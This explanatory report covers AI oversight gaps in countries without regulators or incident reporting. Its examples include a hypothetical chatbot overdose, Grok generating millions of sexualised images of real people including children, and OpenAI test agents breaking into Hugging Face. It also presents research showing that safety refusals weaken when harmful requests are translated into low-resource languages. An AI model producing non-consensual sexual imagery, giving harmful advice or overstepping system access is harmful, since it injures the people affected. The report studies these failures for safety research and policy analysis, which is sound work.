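# What AI systems should do when deployed where no regulator or incident reporting exists

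## What is missing where no AI regulator or incident reporting exists?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in nearly every country use them. A clinic in Lagos can build a service on the same model as a clinic in Berlin, but the public institutions around the two clinics are very different. European Union (EU) law requires the companies behind a high-risk AI product to tell a public authority within days when the product seriously injures someone. Many other countries have no authority that oversees AI and do not require anyone to report an injury, so an injured person there may find no office that accepts the complaint.

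That leaves much to the developer, which trains a model and decides its built-in behaviour, and the deployer, such as a clinic, lender or ministry, which uses the model in a product or service. Both can adopt safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as refusals built into the model, monitoring, human review and compensation. The dispute is over which safeguards they owe people in places where nobody will check.

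### The functions of oversight

In an invented case, a private clinic in a provincial town gives its patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and is built on a large developer's model. A mother asks how much paracetamol syrup to give her feverish two-year-old. The chatbot gets the syrup's strength wrong and recommends a dose five times too high. She follows the advice for two days, and the child goes into hospital with liver damage. This is an AI incident, meaning an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm.

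Five public functions are relevant here. A legislature or ministry sets rules, such as whether a chatbot may name doses at all and what tests it must pass first. Inspectors examine the product before or after it goes into use. An office receives reports when things go wrong. Separately, someone investigates whether the fault lay in the model, the clinic's set-up or the label on the bottle. Finally, recourse gives the family a way to get an explanation, a correction or compensation.

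Countries often write rules for AI without setting up ways to report and respond to incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. It found that about two-thirds have relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, around 40 percent for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards, and only about a quarter for reporting them. The world as a whole probably does worse, because 13 of the 24 are high-income countries and only three are lower-middle- or low-income.

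Inspection is even rarer in poorer regions. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The Eticas Foundation, which published the paper, carries out such audits and wants funders to require more of them, but even a much higher count would leave most systems unexamined. Lack of access is part of the problem. Amnesty International tried to audit a government data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it.

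Richer countries have more bodies that evaluate AI models, but few of these bodies can act on what they find. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found such bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office has that power.

Even where an authority receives incident reports, the rules may not require an independent investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI.

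A country without an AI law still has other laws that can apply to AI. The clinic still owes its patients ordinary medical care, and a court may find it negligent. Consumer law may forbid selling a product that misleads people about what it can do, criminal law may cover gross carelessness, and data protection law may govern the patient's records. Such law is sometimes effective. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge against a face recognition system that the city used to find fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that technical examinations ordered by the court showed the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. In 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional. Even a recommendation can have an effect. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on the country's commercial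 websites now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency advised it.

Each of these laws covers only its own kind of event. A data protection authority takes reports of leaked records, and a financial supervisor takes reports of suspicious payments. Schwab and colleagues observe that even a severe AI incident may trigger no reporting duty if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. The overdose was such an incident. The Buenos Aires case also depended on two organisations able to pursue a constitutional lawsuit, and a family in a provincial town seldom has such help.

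### The reporting chain

A duty to report incidents works only if it has four parts: a body to report to, a definition of what must be reported, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Without a named body, a willing company has nowhere to send its report. If the law is vague about what must be reported, the company decides for itself. Without a deadline, a company can delay indefinitely without breaching the duty, and without a penalty, it can ignore the duty and go unpunished. Reporting regimes outside AI usually have all four parts. The EU's data protection law, for example, names the authority, defines a breach, allows 72 hours to report it and backs the duty with fines.

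Suppose the clinic operates under reporting rules like those in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. A hospital doctor asks the mother where the dose came from and telephones the clinic. Serious harm to a person's health triggers the duty to report, so the clinic has to notify the national authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise, so the clinic has 15 days, or ten if the child dies. It risks a fine if it doesn't report. Once it has the report, the authority can question the developer and warn other clinics that run the same chatbot.

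In a country with no chain, the same telephone call may go no further than the clinic, which can apologise, add a line to the chatbot's instructions and tell no one. The developer's logs, if anyone reads them, show a routine question and a confident answer, with no sign that the exchange was a failure. Other clinics keep using the product. The mother can sue if she can pay a lawyer and prove what the chatbot wrote. She can also complain to the medical council, but it licenses doctors and may have no policy on software. The developer or a hospital network could build a substitute for the missing system, but neither is required to.

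Even a full chain has gaps. If the hospital records an "accidental overdose" and doesn't investigate further, the clinic never learns that it has something to report. If a pharmacist catches the dose before the child swallows it, the EU rule doesn't require a report, because its triggers usually require that harm has already occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) makes the same point about California's law. Each duty also covers only an organisation's own product. If four companies built medicine chatbots on the same model and all four chatbots made the same mistake about the syrup, the authorities would hold four separate reports. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining such reports.

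### How many countries have one

That sample is the best evidence on how common the chain is. Schwab and colleagues chose twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier AI developers but matter as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They took provisions only from the primary texts and consulted outside experts on the results for each jurisdiction. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many tasks, and counted a reporting duty only if serious harm could trigger it, such as death, injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious violation of rights.

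Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. Two of them, France and Germany, are directly subject to EU law. The other eight have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Poverty does not explain that list. Canada has a government institute that evaluates AI models but has attached no reporting duty to it. Expert review attributed Switzerland's lack of a duty to reliance on the EU's AI Act, which reaches beyond the EU's borders.

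Where reporting duties exist, most are incomplete. The sample contains 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 19 of them state no penalty. Only three combine a deadline with a consequence; two are in EU law and one covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Nine provisions address the "provider", the company that places a model or system on the market, which for a general-purpose model is normally its developer. Three of the nine are binding and in force, all of them in EU law. Outside the EU, the sample contains no enforceable duty for developers to report a serious incident. South Korea comes closest to the EU in other respects, with binding risk-management duties on developers, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

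The table compares five of the rules in the mapping with California's, which the mapping leaves out.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Triggering event | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies behind high-risk systems | National authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Serious incident | None fixed ("without undue delay") | Fines |
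| Brazil, resolution on AI in the courts | Courts | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| India, 2026 intermediary rules | Online intermediaries | The appropriate authority | Offence that another law makes reportable | None | Loss of legal protection as an intermediary |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | Incident that may grow into a systemic risk | None fixed ("immediately") | None |
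| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Civil penalties |

The study is a working paper covering twenty jurisdictions that were chosen deliberately, not at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Claims that reporting rules don't exist can also become outdated quickly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) states that as of May 2026 no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York mandated AI-specific reporting. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, appears to be a counterexample. Under it, a state authority receives and verifies incident reports through an online portal and can order a company to suspend or withdraw a system, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on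 Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that most obligations under the law fall on the organisations that market or use a system, while whoever trained the model has only general incident-response duties.

The mapping excludes the United States and China because frontier developers are based there. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents". A report must give the date and nature of the incident, and is exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The bill's text, included in a document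 from the law firm Sidley, also allows members of the public to file reports. Violations carry civil penalties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

SB 53 has all four parts of the chain, but the overdose would still go unreported in California. The law covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and an overdose caused by a misread syrup bottle is none of these. GovAI reports that, according to state officials, even the widely reported break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold. Federal rules remain unfinished. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents at once, and then put an official in charge of designing the process.

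### Rules that do not bind

The data that cover most of the world are older and coarser. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) drew on researchers in 135 countries and covers November 2023 to September 2025. Its unit is the "framework case", roughly one country's coverage of one topic, such as children's rights or transparency, in an official document. In the Global South, which the Index defines as developing economies, 78 percent of these cases are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Much of what poorer countries have adopted is therefore soft law, meaning strategies, guidelines and codes that state expectations nobody can enforce.

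A foreword to the Index attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition in 2024 to the EU's AI Act, so the North's better figure owes much to a single statute. Non-binding documents can also influence companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan read ministry guidance as an order, and a bank anywhere will hesitate to ignore a letter from its supervisor. In both cases, the authority already has power over the company. A foreign developer with no office or licence in the country has less to fear from ignoring a guideline.

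A binding law does not guarantee working institutions either. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of the cases with an active framework, and in 45 percent in the Global South. Only 28 of the 135 countries have built independent oversight bodies, according to the same foreword. The foreword praises Peru for one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, but Peru is among the eight jurisdictions where Schwab's team found no duty to report a serious incident from general-purpose AI.

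### Why few records do not mean few harms

Without mandatory reports, most of what anyone knows about AI incidents comes from public databases that gather news stories. These databases contain few incidents from Africa, which has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of humanity. In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) calculated that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for about 1.3 percent of incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and about 4.2 percent in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project.

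It would be a mistake to read safety into those shares. A count of recorded incidents, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, mixes at least three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to reach a public record. As a rough formula:

records = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In one hypothetical country, patients ask chatbots ten million medicine questions in a year, and one answer in 100,000 injures somebody. That makes 100 injuries, and if one in five reaches the news, there are 20 news records. In a second country, patients ask two million questions in a year, and one answer in 20,000 injures somebody. That also makes 100 injuries, but if one in a hundred reaches the news, there is only one record. The chatbots in the second country are five times as dangerous per question, even though it has fewer records.

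The share of AI harms that gets recorded is probably low in Africa. The databases depend on published stories, and Mengesha and colleagues find that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in the English-language press. Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, and Iradukunda suggests this is because these harms are the easiest to discover. A wrong dose in a clinic leaves no video for a fact-checker to find. Each use of AI may also cause more harm on average, because safeguards work less well in some languages.

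The low shares could partly reflect lower use of AI, but the databases can't show how much. They do show how much a count depends on someone choosing to disclose. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. One of the 2025 entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The increase is far too large to be explained by chatbots becoming more dangerous in a year. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred, and that is probably the honest position for most AI harms in countries without reporting.

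### Three candidate standards

A developer that sells the same model in a country with an AI regulator and incident reporting and in a country with neither has to decide whether it should act differently in the two. There are three main answers.

Under the local-law standard, a company need only do what the law requires where the AI system is used. The clinic and the developer would obey whatever medical, consumer and criminal law the country has. If no law requires them to report the overdose, they may keep it to themselves.

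The uniform standard asks a company to apply the same safeguards in every country. If a developer tests its model on dosing questions before selling to German clinics, and has staff who read the error reports those clinics send in, it must do both in a country with no AI regulator too. The company then meets the standard, whatever risk remains. Patients in that country can still be less protected than a German family, because the family also has the protection of a public authority, which the company does not replace by treating its customers alike.

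Under the more demanding compensating standard, a company should also add safeguards where outside oversight is missing. The clinic might have a pharmacist confirm every dose in the chatbot's answers. The developer might keep its own register of incidents, warn other clinics when one reports an error, and pay families who can show that they were hurt. These safeguards cost money, and some could make the chatbot too slow or too expensive for the town to use at all. A company also can't replace every missing function itself. It can receive reports and pay compensation, but independent investigations and penalties for failing to report incidents require someone outside the company.

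## Do AI companies apply the same safeguards in every country?

AI companies apply only some of their safeguards in every country. A developer usually sells the same trained model everywhere, so the refusals trained into it come with it. The product around the model and the documents about it are much easier to change from country to country, and companies do change them. Whether someone in a country without an AI regulator gets a safeguard therefore depends a good deal on whether the company put it in the model, the product or the documents.

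### The model, the product and the paperwork

Training determines what a model can do and what it tends to refuse. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce such images, and if it can, people may produce them anywhere the model is available. Varying training by country is expensive. A developer that wanted a more cautious model for Germany than for Ghana could reuse some of the training, but it would have to tune, test and maintain two versions and fix later faults in both.

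The product is everything the company adds to the model, such as age checks, filters that scan requests and answers, individual features and standing instructions included in each conversation. Most of this is easy to vary by country. A company can estimate a user's country from an internet address or a payment card and switch a feature off for users who appear to be there, which is called geoblocking. It can turn a protection on in the same way. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, provides for rules that differ by product and by user characteristics such as age. The product also includes human reviewers and complaints staff, who cost money in every country they serve, so a company saves by leaving some countries out.

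The paperwork consists of risk assessments, test results, incident reports and other disclosures. It is the easiest layer to vary between countries, because a company can write a document once and hand it over only where a law requires it. A clinic in Berlin might receive an account of a model's known errors with medicine doses, while a clinic in Lagos using the same model receives only marketing material. The Berlin clinic can act on that account, although the document doesn't prevent overdoses by itself.

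### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social network Musk also owns. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, with requests as short as "remove her clothes". Grok usually would not produce full nudity, but it would put the person in a bikini or underwear and publish the result directly on X. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

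The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made the broadest estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, and classified the sample with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the centre's estimate for sexualised images of children as 23,000, or one every 41 seconds. This estimate is less certain than the total because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The New York Times (2026), using a more conservative count, found 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41 percent of the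 posts.

At first, reporters who asked about the images received only the reply "legacy media lies", but governments had more success. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both intended to restrict access until the company introduced effective safeguards, according to NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). India ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and report back. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Blocking a chatbot requires no AI law or inspectors, so it is one of the few tools open to a country without them. However, a block takes the whole chatbot away from everyone, including people who use it for harmless purposes such as homework.

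X first limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers, on 9 January. It later said this would help hold people who abused the tool accountable. That offers some protection in countries where the abuse is illegal and police enforce the law, but very little elsewhere.

On 14 January X's safety team announced two further restrictions, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. First, X had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, and X named no countries. The second restriction covered newly generated images. X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Some coverage conflated the two. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing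 images with AI in places where it's illegal*, an Associated Press report, opens by describing the editing ban as limited to such places. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, keeps X's distinction and describes the editing ban as worldwide and the generation ban as varying by country.

Even the worldwide restriction covered only the Grok account, one of several ways to reach the model. The Associated Press found the next morning that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's separate website and app. A week later, Engadget noted reports that the app could still be used to undress people in images. This suggests that both restrictions applied to xAI's product and left the model's underlying ability unchanged.

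### What the geoblock left open

After 14 January, a stranger in a country where no law forbids such pictures could no longer have the Grok account alter a woman's photograph. The stranger could still ask Grok for a new picture of a real person in underwear, since Cyber Daily pointed out that generation remained available wherever it was legal. A generator that works from a written description does best with faces it has already learned, so the remaining risk was probably greatest for politicians, actresses and other women in public life.

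X also had to decide for itself where the images were illegal. AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that it was not immediately clear where the geoblock would apply. Many deepfake laws (laws on realistic AI-made images of real people) cover nudity or sexual acts, but the status of images that are "undressed" but not nude is unsettled, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, covers "intimate" imagery, which lawyers typically interpret as nude. A country could therefore have a deepfake law and still fall outside the geoblock, and a country without a regulator would have nobody to ask X which places it covers.

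This was the local-law standard in practice. X had built the safeguard and could have extended it to another country at almost no expense, but applied it only where there was a relevant law. One argument for doing so is that a picture of a real person in a bikini is not always abusive, and a company that applies the strictest country's rule everywhere imposes that country's taste on the rest. Musk went further and called the campaign against the images an "excuse for censorship". But the geoblock depended on the country, not on whether the person pictured had consented.

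Safeguards can be the same in every country and still be inadequate. There is no sign that Grok's safeguards differed much by country before 9 January, and they were poor everywhere. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

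People in countries with strong laws have not had quick relief either. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in mid-October, and the European Commission had not decided its case by early December.

The Commission's case also shows that mandatory risk reports can be of little use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. Europeans can at least criticise the reports, and an authority can fine X over them.

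### OpenAI's rule on localisation

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 limits what the company may change when it adapts ChatGPT to a country. The spec ranks instructions by authority, from fixed rules that nobody can override, including deployers and users, down to guidelines, which are defaults that the context of a conversation can override, such as the one against swearing. A country's adaptation may change the guidelines but should never override anything ranked higher, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

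OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that a localised ChatGPT may change how it speaks but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to omit information, each affected answer must state what kind is missing and why.

The legal exception matters most in countries that have laws on what chatbots may discuss. In a country with no AI law, OpenAI has no legal reason to depart from its defaults, so users there should get the model's ordinary behaviour. That is close to the uniform standard but falls short of the compensating one. The rule also covers only how the model answers, so a company could follow it fully while employing no one to read complaints from much of the world.

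The commitment binds OpenAI only in the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages deployers that build on its models, and organisations that administer ChatGPT for their members, to follow the same principles, but does not require it. The provincial clinic with the medicine chatbot would be one of those deployers. OpenAI's fixed rules and usage policies would still apply to the clinic, but the localisation rule would not stop it from switching off a caution about children's doses that ChatGPT gives by default. The only localised version that OpenAI named in February 2026 was a pilot for students in Estonia. That pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for institutions, so the commitment does not appear to bind OpenAI there either.

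OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but the localisation rule seems to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found no change to the "red line principles", the section that contains the rule, its legal exception and its limit to consumer products. The ranking of instructions also stayed essentially the same. However, the Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, cites OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only use will show how closely they follow it. The comparison with Grok is therefore between one company's stated intentions and another's conduct.

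### Do EU rules raise standards elsewhere?

If companies had to build their safeguards to satisfy the strictest large market, people in countries without a regulator might benefit from a foreign one. Something similar happened with data protection. Companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and then had little reason to run weaker systems for everyone else. Scholars call this the Brussels effect.

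Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether AI will follow the same path as data protection. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. The trained model stays the same everywhere, and only the risk assessments and disclosures change. A company can give European customers the full set of documents and everyone else the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

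Iradukunda (2025) argues, by contrast, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a worldwide baseline for the developers that sign it. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. On this account, its safety measures apply to the model throughout, not to the systems built from it. A signatory could therefore avoid them elsewhere only by making a separate model for each market, and the cost discourages this.

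The two views conflict less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough. The code's safety measures mainly concern those models. Whether a measure reaches users outside the EU depends on whether the developer meets it by changing the model or by changing something around it. If the developer trains the model to refuse a dangerous request, the clinic in Lagos gets the same refusal as the clinic in Berlin. If the developer adds a filter, it can run the filter for European users only, much as X did with its geoblock. A report to an EU authority doesn't directly help anyone in Lagos, but it can help indirectly, because a developer that corrects its model after a German complaint has usually corrected it for everyone.

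The EU's newest ban will test whether AI companies apply the same safeguards in every country. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and the detection of abuse among the safeguards that would satisfy the ban. But the ban covers only the EU market, and a company can confine both safeguards to users there. A company that instead retrained its model to refuse such requests would also protect people outside the EU.

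Other places have added their own protections. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce the measures British law requires against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. California requires chatbot platforms to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Users in Nigeria or Peru get neither protection unless the company chooses to extend it, and a company can restrict an on-screen reminder by location as easily as it can restrict bikini images.

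Even inside the EU, people could still reach nine of the ten most popular AI "nudification" sites a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

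## Do the same safeguards protect people equally in every language and place?

The same safeguards do not protect everyone equally. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can work much less well in Somali than in English. The gap is largest in small and older models, and in several newer ones it is small or reversed. Better translation would not solve the whole problem, because a correct answer is of little use if it sends a patient to a service that the town doesn't have.

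### Why a refusal may not carry over

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection in many languages, with far more English than anything else. The developer then trains it to behave well, often by having people rate its answers, and it learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. This safety training rarely takes place outside English, and when it does, it covers only a handful of languages with plenty of text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on testing for weapons and hacking risks.

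Hausa has tens of millions of speakers but is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text is available for training and testing models. A model may know enough Hausa to answer a question about poisons but have seen almost no Hausa examples of questions it should decline. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes the weaker safeguards in these languages to uneven language coverage in training data and too few ratings from native speakers.

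Whether English safety training protects Hausa speakers depends on how the model represents refusal. As a model reads a request, each layer of its network turns the text into a long list of numbers. Harmful and harmless requests in English produce systematically different lists. Researchers subtract the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get the refusal direction, so called because a model tends to refuse when a request moves its numbers that way. If harmful requests in Hausa move the numbers in the same direction, the English training should work in Hausa too. Otherwise, the model may understand a harmful request and answer it.

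Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. They calculated the direction for English, *r*(E), and for each other language, *r*(L), and then measured how much of the English direction the other language retains:

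share retained = [*r*(E) · *r*(L)] ÷ [*r*(E) · *r*(E)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. A share of 100 percent would mean that a harmful request in the other language pushes the model towards refusal as far as an English one does, and zero would mean that it doesn't push the model that way at all. The main results cover three models and four languages, which makes twelve combinations. For directly translated requests, the share was below 10 percent in eleven of the twelve, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent. Native speakers also read the models' answers, and in one case Mistral complied with a harmful request, answering in fluent Swahili.

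These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their developers do not specifically train them for safety in African languages. The measurements show only a correlation, and the models split Amharic words into so many fragments that the numbers for that language may be distorted. Other researchers have found that the refusal direction is the same across languages. Oppong and colleagues reply that earlier evidence of transfer comes mostly from languages with more text. Both findings could be right if a model uses one direction for the languages it handles well but not for the rest.

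### Measured gaps in African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90 percent in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

The true gap is probably smaller. With 14 requests, a single answer shifts the result by seven percentage points. Only the English requests were blunt, so the comparison mixes the effects of language and wording. The software that sorted the answers looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

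*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) avoided most of these problems. Dahir gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear text. He also gave each model 50 harmless requests in Somali to see whether it could use the language at all.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
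|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

The four models refused far less often in Somali than in English, but they gave only slightly more harmful help. They complied with 21 of 400 requests in English and 30 of 400 in Somali, and only nine of those 30 answers were coherent passages of Somali. In response to the Somali requests, the models mostly produced text that was off topic, repetitive or in the wrong language. A low refusal rate in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence that a model is helping people do harm. It may show only that the model can't use the language, which is a different danger for a clinic that relies on the model.

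Larger models have smaller gaps between languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI bodies from several countries, including Kenya, tested two larger open-weight models in ten languages. Human reviewers made the final judgments on the answers. Safeguards in the other nine languages, including Swahili, were slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent. In Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which a simple count of warnings would miss. The test used few reviewers and a single run for each language.

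### No simple decline in newer models

A 2023 study of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues did much to establish the view that safeguards weaken steadily as text in a language gets scarcer, though later models fit that pattern less neatly. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the study found that harmful requests succeeded 79 percent of the time when translated into low-resource languages and less than 15 percent of the time in languages with plenty of text.

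*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. It used 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, and each request was sent ten times to 61 configurations of models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model run at a particular randomness setting. Another AI model graded the 1.9 million responses, and human graders agreed with it on whether a response was safe or unsafe more than 93 percent of the time.

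A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the request or the language is to blame. Zhang and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from exam research, which separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every request, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. α reflects how well the request separates safer models from less safe ones. A large τ indicates a specific weakness, such as a question about weapons that models handle well in English and badly in Swahili. The largest values were mostly in low-resource languages and in physical harms such as theft and weapons.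 Poor translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, though serious mistranslations caused some of the extreme cases.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, and a check showed that it rarely failed to understand the question. Much of the difference comes from Grok's poor safeguards in English, so the lower Bengali rate doesn't mean that Bengali speakers were well protected. GPT models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Answers in low-resource languages were also less consistent, so a model might refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. None of the ten languages is as scarce in digital text as Igala, so the study can't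 establish how safe the models are in Igala.

The results for Hausa also differ by company. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three leading models of late 2025 on 60 harmful requests based on Nigerian circumstances, each in several wordings. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. GPT-5.1 answered safely 45.4 percent of the time in English and 30.8 percent in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly safer in Hausa, at 27.9 percent compared with 25.4 percent in English. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from about 37 percent in English to about 45 percent in Hausa, which Said and Sani attribute to the model refusing when it is uncertain. Despite this higher average, Claude gave unsafe answers in Hausa to ten requests that it handled safely in English.

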